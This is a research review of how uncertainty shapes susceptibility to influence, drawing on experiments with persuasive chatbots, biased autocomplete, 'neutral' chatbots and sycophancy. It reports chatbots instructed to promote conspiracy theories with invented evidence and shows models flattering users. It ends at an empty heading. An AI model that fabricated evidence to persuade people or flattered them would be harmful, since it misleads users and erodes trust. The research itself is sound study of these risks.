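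Gudjonsson's test of suggestibility follows this reasoning. People hear a short story and then answer 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The examiner firmly tells them they have made errors and asks the questions again. The test separately scores how often they yield to a misleading question the first time and how often they change an answer after the criticism. It concerns memory, where there is a right answer, and it puts people under pressure. A hiker asking about boots is under much less pressure, but she may still feel she ought to have an answer when an adviser asks whether she cares more about weight or grip.

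Experiments on advice measure the effect of trust. They usually ask a person for an estimate, show her an adviser's estimate and let her revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes, so the hiker who moves from 50 to 66 on a suggestion of 70 gives it a weight of 80%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description implied poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it implied good advice. People should move 50% of the way if they think the adviser is as accurate as they are, so these averages suggest that they generally treat a stranger's estimate as less precise than their own.

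When advisers were described neutrally, people moved further toward the advice on subjective or uncertain estimates, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of a share price, than on objective ones. This supports the averaging model, but Bailey and colleagues grouped matters of opinion with uncertain forecasts. They also cite an experiment in which people took less advice on matters of taste than on difficult factual questions. Someone unsure which boots she will like may reasonably think a stranger knows even less.

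The value of advice about a preference depends partly on whether the adviser has similar tastes. An expert mountaineer may know a lot about boots and still be a poor guide for someone who wants to walk slowly and stop for lunch. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* reports a study of over 700 young people that used the same kind of model as Reiter and colleagues. Its model includes a separate quantity for how similar a person expects others' tastes to be to her own.

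### Close choices and small pushes

Unsure people could also change their choices more often without changing how much they want anything. A person who is nearly indifferent needs only a small push to switch. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve, in which the chance of choosing an option is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the person wants that option than the alternative. The curve allows for random influences such as mood or attention.

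If light and heavy boots appeal equally to a hiker, d is 0 and the hiker picks the light pair 50% of the time. A suggestion that adds 0.5 to the light pair's appeal raises that figure to 62%. If the light pair trails by 3, the same suggestion raises its chance only from about 5% to 8%. The suggestion shifts preference by the same amount in both cases, but it changes about four times as many choices when the boots appeal equally. The relative increase, however, is larger when the light pair trails, at about 60% compared with 24%.

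Being nearly indifferent between options is different from being unsure how much one wants them. A shopper may be completely sure that she does not care whether her boots are brown or grey. In the averaging model, a suggestion would barely change how much she wants the brown pair, although it could easily decide which pair she buys. Another shopper may strongly prefer leather but be unsure, because she has never worn it. A suggestion could greatly reduce her liking for leather and still leave it her first choice. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to record not only what people choose but also how they rate each option and, separately, how sure they are.

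In *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?*, Venema, Kroese and colleagues (2020) looked for such effects using nudges, which change how choices appear but leave every option open. They had 255 people label colours as blue or green while a bar at the top of the screen showed how earlier participants had supposedly voted. A control group saw no bar. For ambiguous turquoise shades, people who noticed a bar favouring green chose green 74% of the time, compared with 57% in the control group. A bar favouring blue had no detectable effect, perhaps because the shades already looked slightly green.

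Only about half of the people who saw a bar reported noticing it. Leaving out the others weakens the comparison, because those who noticed it may differ from those who did not. With everyone included, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Naming a colour is also closer to stating a belief than stating a preference.

In the second experiment, Venema and colleagues had 97 meat-eaters accept or reject 100 supermarket products, and then 100 similar ones with a bar claiming that 82% of earlier participants had rejected each meat product. Participants accepted 31% of the meat products without the bar and 28% with it, a difference that could have been chance. However, the bar had more effect on people who felt more conflicted about eating meat. These people also accepted less meat overall, so the bar may have encouraged a leaning they already had. Everyone saw the products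 without the bar first, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bar from that of doing the task twice.

People with clear plans seem harder to influence. Venema and colleagues describe a programme that moved people's tax refunds into savings unless they opted out. It had no effect on people who had already planned how to spend the money.

### When doubt makes people harder to persuade

Doubt can also make people think harder. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton (2001) compared emotions that go with certainty, such as anger and contentment, with emotions that go with uncertainty, such as worry and surprise. People feeling the uncertain emotions relied less on whether a message came from an expert and paid more attention to the quality of its arguments. This suggests that an unsure hiker may be easier to persuade with good reasons but harder to persuade with weak ones or an impressive title.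 However, the study changed people's emotions, and a hiker can be unsure about boots without feeling worried.

Certainty does not always make an attitude harder to change. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*) ran three experiments in which they made people more or less certain of attitudes that were either one-sided or ambivalent. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion, as earlier research had found, but it made ambivalent attitudes less resistant. The researchers concluded that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has.

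People who are sure that they are torn are a problem for any simple version of the averaging model. A hiker torn between protecting her ankles and saving $90 might put herself at 50 and be quite sure that her feelings are mixed. Treating her certainty as a small SD implies that she will hardly move. The experiments suggest that she may move more than someone who only suspects that she is torn. Research that sorts people by one question about how sure they are could therefore put the most persuadable people in the wrong group.

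People with weak opinions may also escape influence because they never hear the message. Zaller argued that people who pay little attention to politics would be easy to persuade but receive few political messages, while the most attentive receive many but reject those that conflict with their views. The people who change their minds most are therefore often those who pay moderate attention. People who ask for advice lose the protection of not hearing the message, because they usually read the answer.

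### Moving further can be reasonable

An unsure person who moves a long way towards a suggestion may be responding rationally. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* applies this argument even to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. People rarely misjudge such simple lines, so a participant who heard several others agree on a different answer had good reason to doubt her own. Some of those who went along with the group may therefore have been reasoning sensibly, whether or not they also gave in to pressure.

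Openness to influence can also bring benefits. Among the under-18s in the study by Reiter and colleagues, those who had shifted further towards the partner reported slightly larger improvements in their friendships about 18 months later. The researchers found no link between shifting and later use of alcohol, cigarettes or cannabis.

The averaging model also shows how reasonable learning can go wrong. The hiker should move to 66 if the suggestion has an SD of 10. If its SD is 40 but she takes it for 10, she still moves to 66 when she should move only to 54. The extra 12 points come from misjudging the source, and this error is larger when she is unsure. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* warns that misleading information can spread when people express confidence that the facts do not support. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants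 adjusted the weight they gave advice to suit the adviser but still did not make the best use of it.

A person can eventually learn how reliable a source of factual advice is by checking its estimates against the right answers. If the hiker is constructing her preference as she chooses, she may have no right answer to check against. The formula may still predict how far her preference shifts, but it cannot show that she has learned what she wanted.

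## What experiments with AI show about people who are unsure

The averaging model predicts that a chatbot's suggestion will move an unsure person further than a sure one. In experiments with AI, unsure people do move a long way, but the main studies have not established that they move further because they are unsure. Studies that recruit only unsure people cannot show whether surer people would have moved just as far in the same conversation. Comparing the two groups helps, but they may differ in other ways, such as how much they know or how far they trust AI. To isolate the effect of certainty, researchers would have to change how sure people are and then give everyone the same suggestion.

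### People who started in the middle

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. Participants explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and a language model screened out those whose answers showed firm belief or rejection. Participants then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each remaining participant discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it.

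| Chatbot | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers allowed the chatbots to invent evidence in every row except the third. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a chatbot that raised belief usually made people less accurate. The conversations were short, and half of those with GPT-4o took less than six minutes.

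Costello and colleagues report the 13.6-point rise as 1.19 standard deviations (SD), which would be very large for a study of persuasion. But they recruited only people near the middle of the scale, which reduced the SD of the first ratings to about 11 points. On a scale with an SD of 25, the same rise would be about 0.5 SD. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour, a difference the averages don't show.

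After the chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told everyone who had heard it that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Although these people had become more convinced, their minds were not hard to change, at least within minutes and once they knew about the deception.

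The researchers left out committed believers and sceptics because the two groups differ psychologically, which would have made it harder to compare arguing for a theory with arguing against it. As a result, the study cannot show whether surer people would have changed their beliefs less. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that talking to an AI lowered belief even among people who seemed entrenched.

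The unsure participants also differed widely in how far they moved. The estimated gap between where the two kinds of chatbot would leave a person ranged from 17.5 points in the least movable quarter to 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI and more educated people moved less. Politics, religiosity, race and age were not reliably linked to how far people moved.

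### Opposed and undecided voters

Voters often have a preference before they talk to a chatbot. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a 100-point scale, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one candidate, and then rated their preference again.

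In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where people who talked to chatbots promoting rival candidates ended up about 10 points apart. In all three countries, the chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the promoted candidate than on people who already supported that candidate.

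The American and Canadian analyses cannot show whether opposed voters moved more than undecided ones, because the researchers classed everyone as a supporter of one candidate or the other. They grouped people who leaned slightly towards Harris with her most committed voters. The middle of the scale was also hard to interpret. In the referees' reports, which Nature published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu asked whether a rating of 50 meant that a voter liked both candidates equally, disliked both or had no interest in either.

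Opposed voters also have more room to move. A chatbot praising Harris can add at most 5 points to the rating of someone whose preference for her is already 95 out of 100, but it could add far more to a Trump supporter's. A fairer test compares people who started with the same preference but talked to opposing candidates' chatbots. The gap between these groups did not vary significantly with starting preference in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and varied only slightly in the American one. The greater movement among opponents may therefore partly reflect the limits of the scale. However, Lin and colleagues tested only whether the gap rose or fell steadily across the scale, which could miss a peak in the middle, where undecided voters would be.

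Their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs does separate people with moderate views from those with strong ones. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group. Strong supporters who talked to a chatbot against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive than their control group. The 193 people with less extreme views had no control group. Each talked to a chatbot for or against the measure, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. If the two chatbots had equal effects, each moved people by about 11 points, less than the shift among strong opponents and more than the shift among strong supporters. People with moderate views may also be quite sure of them, so even a larger effect in this group would not have shown that uncertainty was the cause.

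*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with AI. The most persuasive version moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Here too, people who disagreed had more room to move on the scale.

### Knowledge, involvement and trust

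Lin and colleagues tested whether the size of the effect depended on any of the characteristics they had measured, including political interest, political involvement, trust in AI and the importance people gave to policy. They did not measure how sure people were of their preference between the candidates.

The researchers write in their replies to the referees that more politically involved people consistently moved less and people who trusted AI moved more, though involved people and people who distrusted AI still moved by a significant amount. They found no evidence that gender, education or race made a difference, but older people may have moved less. These analyses were exploratory, and involvement is only a rough substitute for certainty. Someone who follows politics closely may be surer of her vote, but she may also have heard the chatbot's arguments before.

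Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effects were so small because most Americans had already heard a great deal about Donald Trump, so a few more facts would add little. This explanation fits the averaging model. But the United States also differs from Canada and Poland in other ways, such as its two-party system, and the experiments didn't vary how much voters knew about the candidates.

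### When the chatbot favours a first leaning

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user. Critics worry that it pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on what the person wanted, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

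Each participant faced ten of the decisions and, before each one, said which of two options she leaned toward. The researchers then randomly assigned her to decide without help, to talk for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or to talk to one instructed to make her feel confident in her leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

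The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected it to drive them further apart. Without AI, the two groups' decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart, and talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Part of this narrowing came from three yes-or-no decisions, where people who change their minds can only move towards the other group. When those three decisions were measured by ratings of certainty instead, the gap narrowed by 0.13 SD.

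The effect did not differ significantly between decisions with a correct answer and those that depended on preference. The coffee decision was the only one on which people clearly seemed to move further apart, and this result was borderline. With 30 decisions tested, one such result could easily occur by chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people moved closer together because the chatbot gave them useful information. On decisions with a correct answer, people who talked to it made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and a larger share of its considerations opposed the user's leaning. Matters of preference have no correct answer to check against. Two people who differ in generosity can reasonably give different amounts, so a smaller gap between them may not be an improvement. Each may have thought of something she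 had neglected, or both may have drifted towards whatever the chatbot tended to recommend.

Agreement from a chatbot does have an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of whose considerations supported the user's leaning, narrowed the gap by only 0.03 SD, which could have been chance. Even so, it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from AI and discount it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users.

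People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users will keep demanding more flattery. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model's replies favoured the user's leaning on average, but sycophancy had not risen since 2024.

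The study cannot show whether people with weak leanings moved most, because it recorded which way people leaned but not how strongly. Someone with no leaning still had to choose one, and may have formed a preference by answering.

### How AI changes certainty

Participants in the same study became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot, even about decisions that depended only on their own preferences. On decisions with a correct answer, the extra confidence was partly justified, since their answers had improved. But AI can make people more confident even when its advice is wrong.

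*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

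People declined fewer questions with AI even when mistakes cost them money. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They declined 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. In another experiment, with no money at stake, some participants saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not. They declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer.

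In an experiment that did not pay participants for accuracy, Marcoccia and colleagues found that the average confidence rating rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. They argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants had little way of knowing how bad the advice was, and AI usually does better on easier questions, so some may have misjudged how reliable the AI was.

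The questions about films had right answers, so these experiments do not measure preferences. They do indicate that an AI's suggestion could matter even if it changed no settled view. A hiker who would otherwise have said she did not yet know which boots she wanted may name a pair after a chatbot suggests it, and feel surer of that choice than she should.

Political conversations with AI can instead make people less confident in their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people, some of whom talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken the view a person had stated, while a control group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that the AI could raise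 it.

These results are compatible. People answering film questions or deciding how much to share had to choose an answer, and the AI gave them something to base it on. People with political opinions already had a view, so arguments for it may have told them little new, while arguments against it gave them reasons to doubt. Those who were already very confident also could not become much more confident.

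These experiments measured how talking to AI affected people's certainty, so they do not show that lower certainty makes people easier to persuade. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* has the same limitation. It measured people's confidence in their views after a political conversation, which may have changed that confidence, so the answers cannot identify who was unsure beforehand.

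### Why comparing sure and unsure people can mislead

In Canada, Lin and colleagues also asked supporters of Mark Carney how likely they were to vote, then had some of them talk to a chatbot that encouraged them to vote. The average stated likelihood rose by 5.4 points among those who had first answered below 100% and fell by 1.2 points among those who had answered 100%. The fall is probably due to regression to the mean, not to the chatbot putting people off voting. Someone who says 100% can only stay there or come down, and some of these people had probably given a higher answer than they would have on another day. Lin and colleagues explain a similar pattern in Poland this way.

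Regression to the mean can make unsure people look easier to persuade, because their answers vary more from one occasion to the next. Suppose a group of sure hikers and a group of unsure hikers both rate light boots at 30 out of 100, and a chatbot then recommends light boots to both. The sure hikers' usual rating is 32, and the unsure hikers' is 40. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the unsure hikers will appear to move 10 points towards its suggestion when they rate the boots again, and the sure hikers only 2.

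Random assignment solves this problem if researchers compare people who started out equally sure but heard opposite suggestions. Both groups would have drifted by the same amount, so the drift cancels out. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, for example, regression to the mean cannot explain the gap of nearly 26 points between people who heard a case for their theory and those who heard a case against it.

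Even then, people who are sure what they want may change their choices less because they know more, trust AI less or have chosen boots before. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

A better experiment would randomize both the suggestion and how certain people are. The researchers could ask people to compare two unfamiliar pairs of boots, one light and one heavy, and rate which they prefer. They could then make a random half less sure without giving them a reason to prefer either pair. They might say, for example, that people often change such ratings after a day's walking. A separate group could rate the boots again at this point, to check that certainty had fallen but the average rating had not changed.

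A chatbot would then recommend the light pair to some people at each level of certainty and the heavy pair to others, and everyone would choose a pair to keep. If uncertainty makes people easier to influence, the recommendation should affect choices more among the people whom the researchers had made less sure. The experiment should also include people who are torn between the two pairs, because greater certainty may make them easier to influence.

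Such an experiment would have to be large. If final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and the two recommendations left people 10 points apart on average, researchers would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They would need about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting that the gap was 5 points wider among unsure people. The Massachusetts experiment, which came closest to comparing moderate people with committed ones, had 501 participants.

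## Influence from writing suggestions and neutral conversation

In the political experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue, and participants could see that it was arguing. Much everyday help from AI involves no open argument, as when an email program offers to finish a sentence or a chatbot lists things to consider and leaves the decision to the user. People who don't yet know what they think have little reason to be on guard in these cases, because no one seems to be trying to persuade them.

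### Writing with autocomplete

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds wrote with GPT-3, which proposed the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had set it up to favour either a positive or a critical view of social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

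The researchers chose a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views, so many participants may have been forming their opinions as they wrote. But they did not ask for those opinions beforehand, because answering might have committed people to a position. The experiment therefore cannot show whether undecided people changed their views more than others did.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by an overlapping team, with 2,582 people in all, that compared autocomplete with a plain list of arguments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions favouring testing,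 each about 24 words long and generated by GPT-3.5, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that hid the study's purpose by mixing the question about testing with unrelated ones.

People who wrote with the autocomplete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

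In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some had help from a version of GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows a change from views that people stated before they saw any suggestions.

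Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who had used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift. In the earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of people noticed the slant when it went against their opinion, but only 10% did when it matched it. Disagreement seems to help people notice a slant, so someone with no opinion yet may find it hard to notice one.

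In both studies the researchers deliberately made the assistants strongly biased. A commercial product may be less biased, but it could still have a bias that nobody intended. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which AI tools that tidy up social media posts tilted the posts towards one side of a debate, even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

### Why co-writing changes attitudes

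Participants in a hurry may simply have accepted whatever the assistant offered. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant had more effect on the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also affected those who took four to six minutes. Convenience also explains what people wrote better than it explains their answers to a survey afterwards.

The suggestions could also have given people arguments that were new to them. If that were the whole explanation, the list should have worked about as well as the autocomplete. However, the two conditions differed in timing as well as in whether people wrote with the AI. An argument that appears just as someone is wondering what to say next probably gets more attention than one she read on a list some minutes earlier.

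According to self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. A woman who has never thought about standardized testing might read back three sentences she wrote in favour of it and conclude that she supports it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a person who has written something she disagrees with feels uncomfortable and changes her attitude to match. Self-perception should affect unsure people most, because they have little other evidence of their attitudes, whereas dissonance should hardly affect them, because what they wrote contradicts nothing they believed. Researchers could test this by asking people, some weeks before they write, how sure they are of their views.

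Neither theory easily explains why attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with autocomplete in the first experiment who accepted none of its suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Those who accepted none in the later experiment therefore probably started further from its position, which makes it harder to explain why they ended up closer to it. Some may also have reworded a suggestion, in which case the assistant did affect what they wrote.

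A third explanation, biased scanning, could apply even to people who accept none of the suggestions. The suggestions bring one side's points to mind, which makes those points easier to recall when people give their opinions in the survey. This resembles query theory, in which the thoughts that come first make later ones harder to retrieve. Biased scanning is probably the best explanation for the people who accepted nothing, though several processes could operate at once. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify the mechanism. One way to identify it would be to show people a recording of someone else writing an essay with the suggestions visible. If their attitudes shifted just as much, writing the essay oneself would not be necessary for the effect.

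### Chatbots told to recommend nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that had no side to take, unlike an assistant that favours standardized testing. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, a person has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that both partners like. In another, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away. Each dilemma set someone's own interests against ties to other people, so it resembled the position of a person who is torn between values.

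Participants dealt with the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told these chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or promote a value. Every conversation began with the same question about the main things worth weighing, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants, the control group, instead used the same screen to read a fixed AI-written passage of about 350 words that restated considerations already present in the dilemma.

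After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a third of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questionnaire briefly describes people who care about different things, and respondents rate how like them each person is, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Descriptions about openness to change or self-enhancement (achievement and power) measure personal focus. Those about conservation (such as security and tradition) or self-transcendence (concern for others and the wider world) measure social focus. The researchers subtracted the average social rating from the average personal one, so zero means equal weight on both. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal items and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4.

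All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, scores had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 SD). The average participant in each chatbot group had moved to the personal side. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared.

Most of the shift came from people rating self-enhancement higher. They did not report caring much less about others, so ambition had become more important relative to everything else. How much people liked the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their ratings shifted.

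The experiment cannot isolate conversation as the cause. The chatbots could raise considerations that the fixed passage left out, and people who talked to them spent about four minutes longer on the task. Thinking longer about somebody else's career might make achievement seem more important, regardless of what prompted it. Rahman and colleagues also did not record which option people recommended, so the shift may not have changed people's advice.

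Even a brief shift could matter if it comes just before a decision. Someone who discusses a job offer with a chatbot and accepts it the same evening may decide while her priorities are still altered. If she waits until the weekend, the effect may have gone. Some effects last longer. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, chatbots were instructed to change people's moral judgments, and the changes lasted two weeks.

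It is unclear why all three chatbots moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues point to audits in which language models expressed values typical of rich Western countries, where people tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement. Participants picked up wording from their conversations, since their advice shared more words with their own chatbot's replies than with the same model's replies to another person about the same dilemma. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among 496 people, who adopted a chatbot's words after a brief exchange and kept using them after an unrelated task. But in the experiment on values, people who borrowed more words did not reliably shift more, so borrowed language does not yet explain the change.

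### Choosing whom to confide in

A conversation can also change what people think of the AI they are talking to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people prefer to discuss emotional or personal matters with an AI or a human. The AI had no instructions to promote itself.

In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, and gave chatbots and human listeners the same instruction to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

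Most of this gap seems to have come from people who talked to a human stranger and then wanted to do so again, rather than from people being drawn to AI after using it. Among those who talked to a human, the share who chose AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to an AI, about 68% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the first question was about an experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one.

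A longer study that the researchers ran with OpenAI gives clearer evidence of a move towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

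| Daily topic | Would choose AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Daily ChatGPT use alone was not enough to change people's preference for a human over an AI, since those who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed theirs. In the other two groups, more people came to choose AI. Only the group with personal topics had a clearly larger drop in choosing a human than the non-personal group, and even in that group, far more people still chose a human than an AI.

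These figures describe what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants actually turned to. The analysis also covers fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many dropped out or missed sessions. Among those who remained, 31.6% of people with personal topics already chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of people with non-personal ones. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT may have been more likely to drop out.

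The change in preference may be ordinary learning from trying an option, rather than a distortion. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Five minutes of chat is enough to learn how it feels to confide in an AI, but too short to learn what one might lose over several years by confiding less in friends.

### Persuasive techniques and flattery in ordinary answers

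Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in answers to everyday questions. They took 40 posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, turned each into a question, and had five language models answer simulated users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the answers against a list of 40 techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the chatbot replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Human commenters relied more on negative emotion and personal experience.

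The figure for chatbots sounds alarming mainly because the list of persuasive techniques is broad. It includes logical appeals, evidence and encouragement, so a chatbot that told the hiker to buy waterproof boots because her route crosses streams would count as using one, even though it gave her a reason she could inspect, as a good adviser should. Framing, which appeared in 34.3% of replies, is more concerning because it can change how an option looks without adding any reason to want it. Because the audit used simulated users, it shows how chatbots write but not whether they change people's minds.

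Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured how people's opinions changed after they talked aloud with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, about whether feminism has gone too far. The 616 participants, all in Britain, rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to hold one of the two positions, and others to one with no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without any AI, so the comparison allows for the effect of simply thinking about the question.

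Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the chatbot argued for that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite one. The chatbot given no position to argue for still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", about as much as the "too far" chatbot moved them in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to a tendency the model acquired in training, but they acknowledge that good arguments on one side may also have been easier to find.

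The study also examined sycophancy, defined as reinforcing the user's opinion without really challenging it. An AI judge detected sycophancy in 98% of conversations with the chatbot that had no position and in 87% of the others. Sycophancy made people feel more aligned with the chatbot and rate the chatbot as more persuasive, but it had no detectable link with how far their opinions changed. It also did not reliably push people further in the direction they already leaned.

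This is weak evidence that flattery has no effect. Only about one conversation in ten lacked it, so the comparison group was small, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the chatbot with no position. The researchers also did not assign flattery at random. Conlon and Schwardmann did vary it at random, and found that a more flattering chatbot did less to bring people with opposite leanings closer together. The voice study does show that how persuaded people feel is a poor guide to whether their opinions have changed.

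### Could any helper be neutral?

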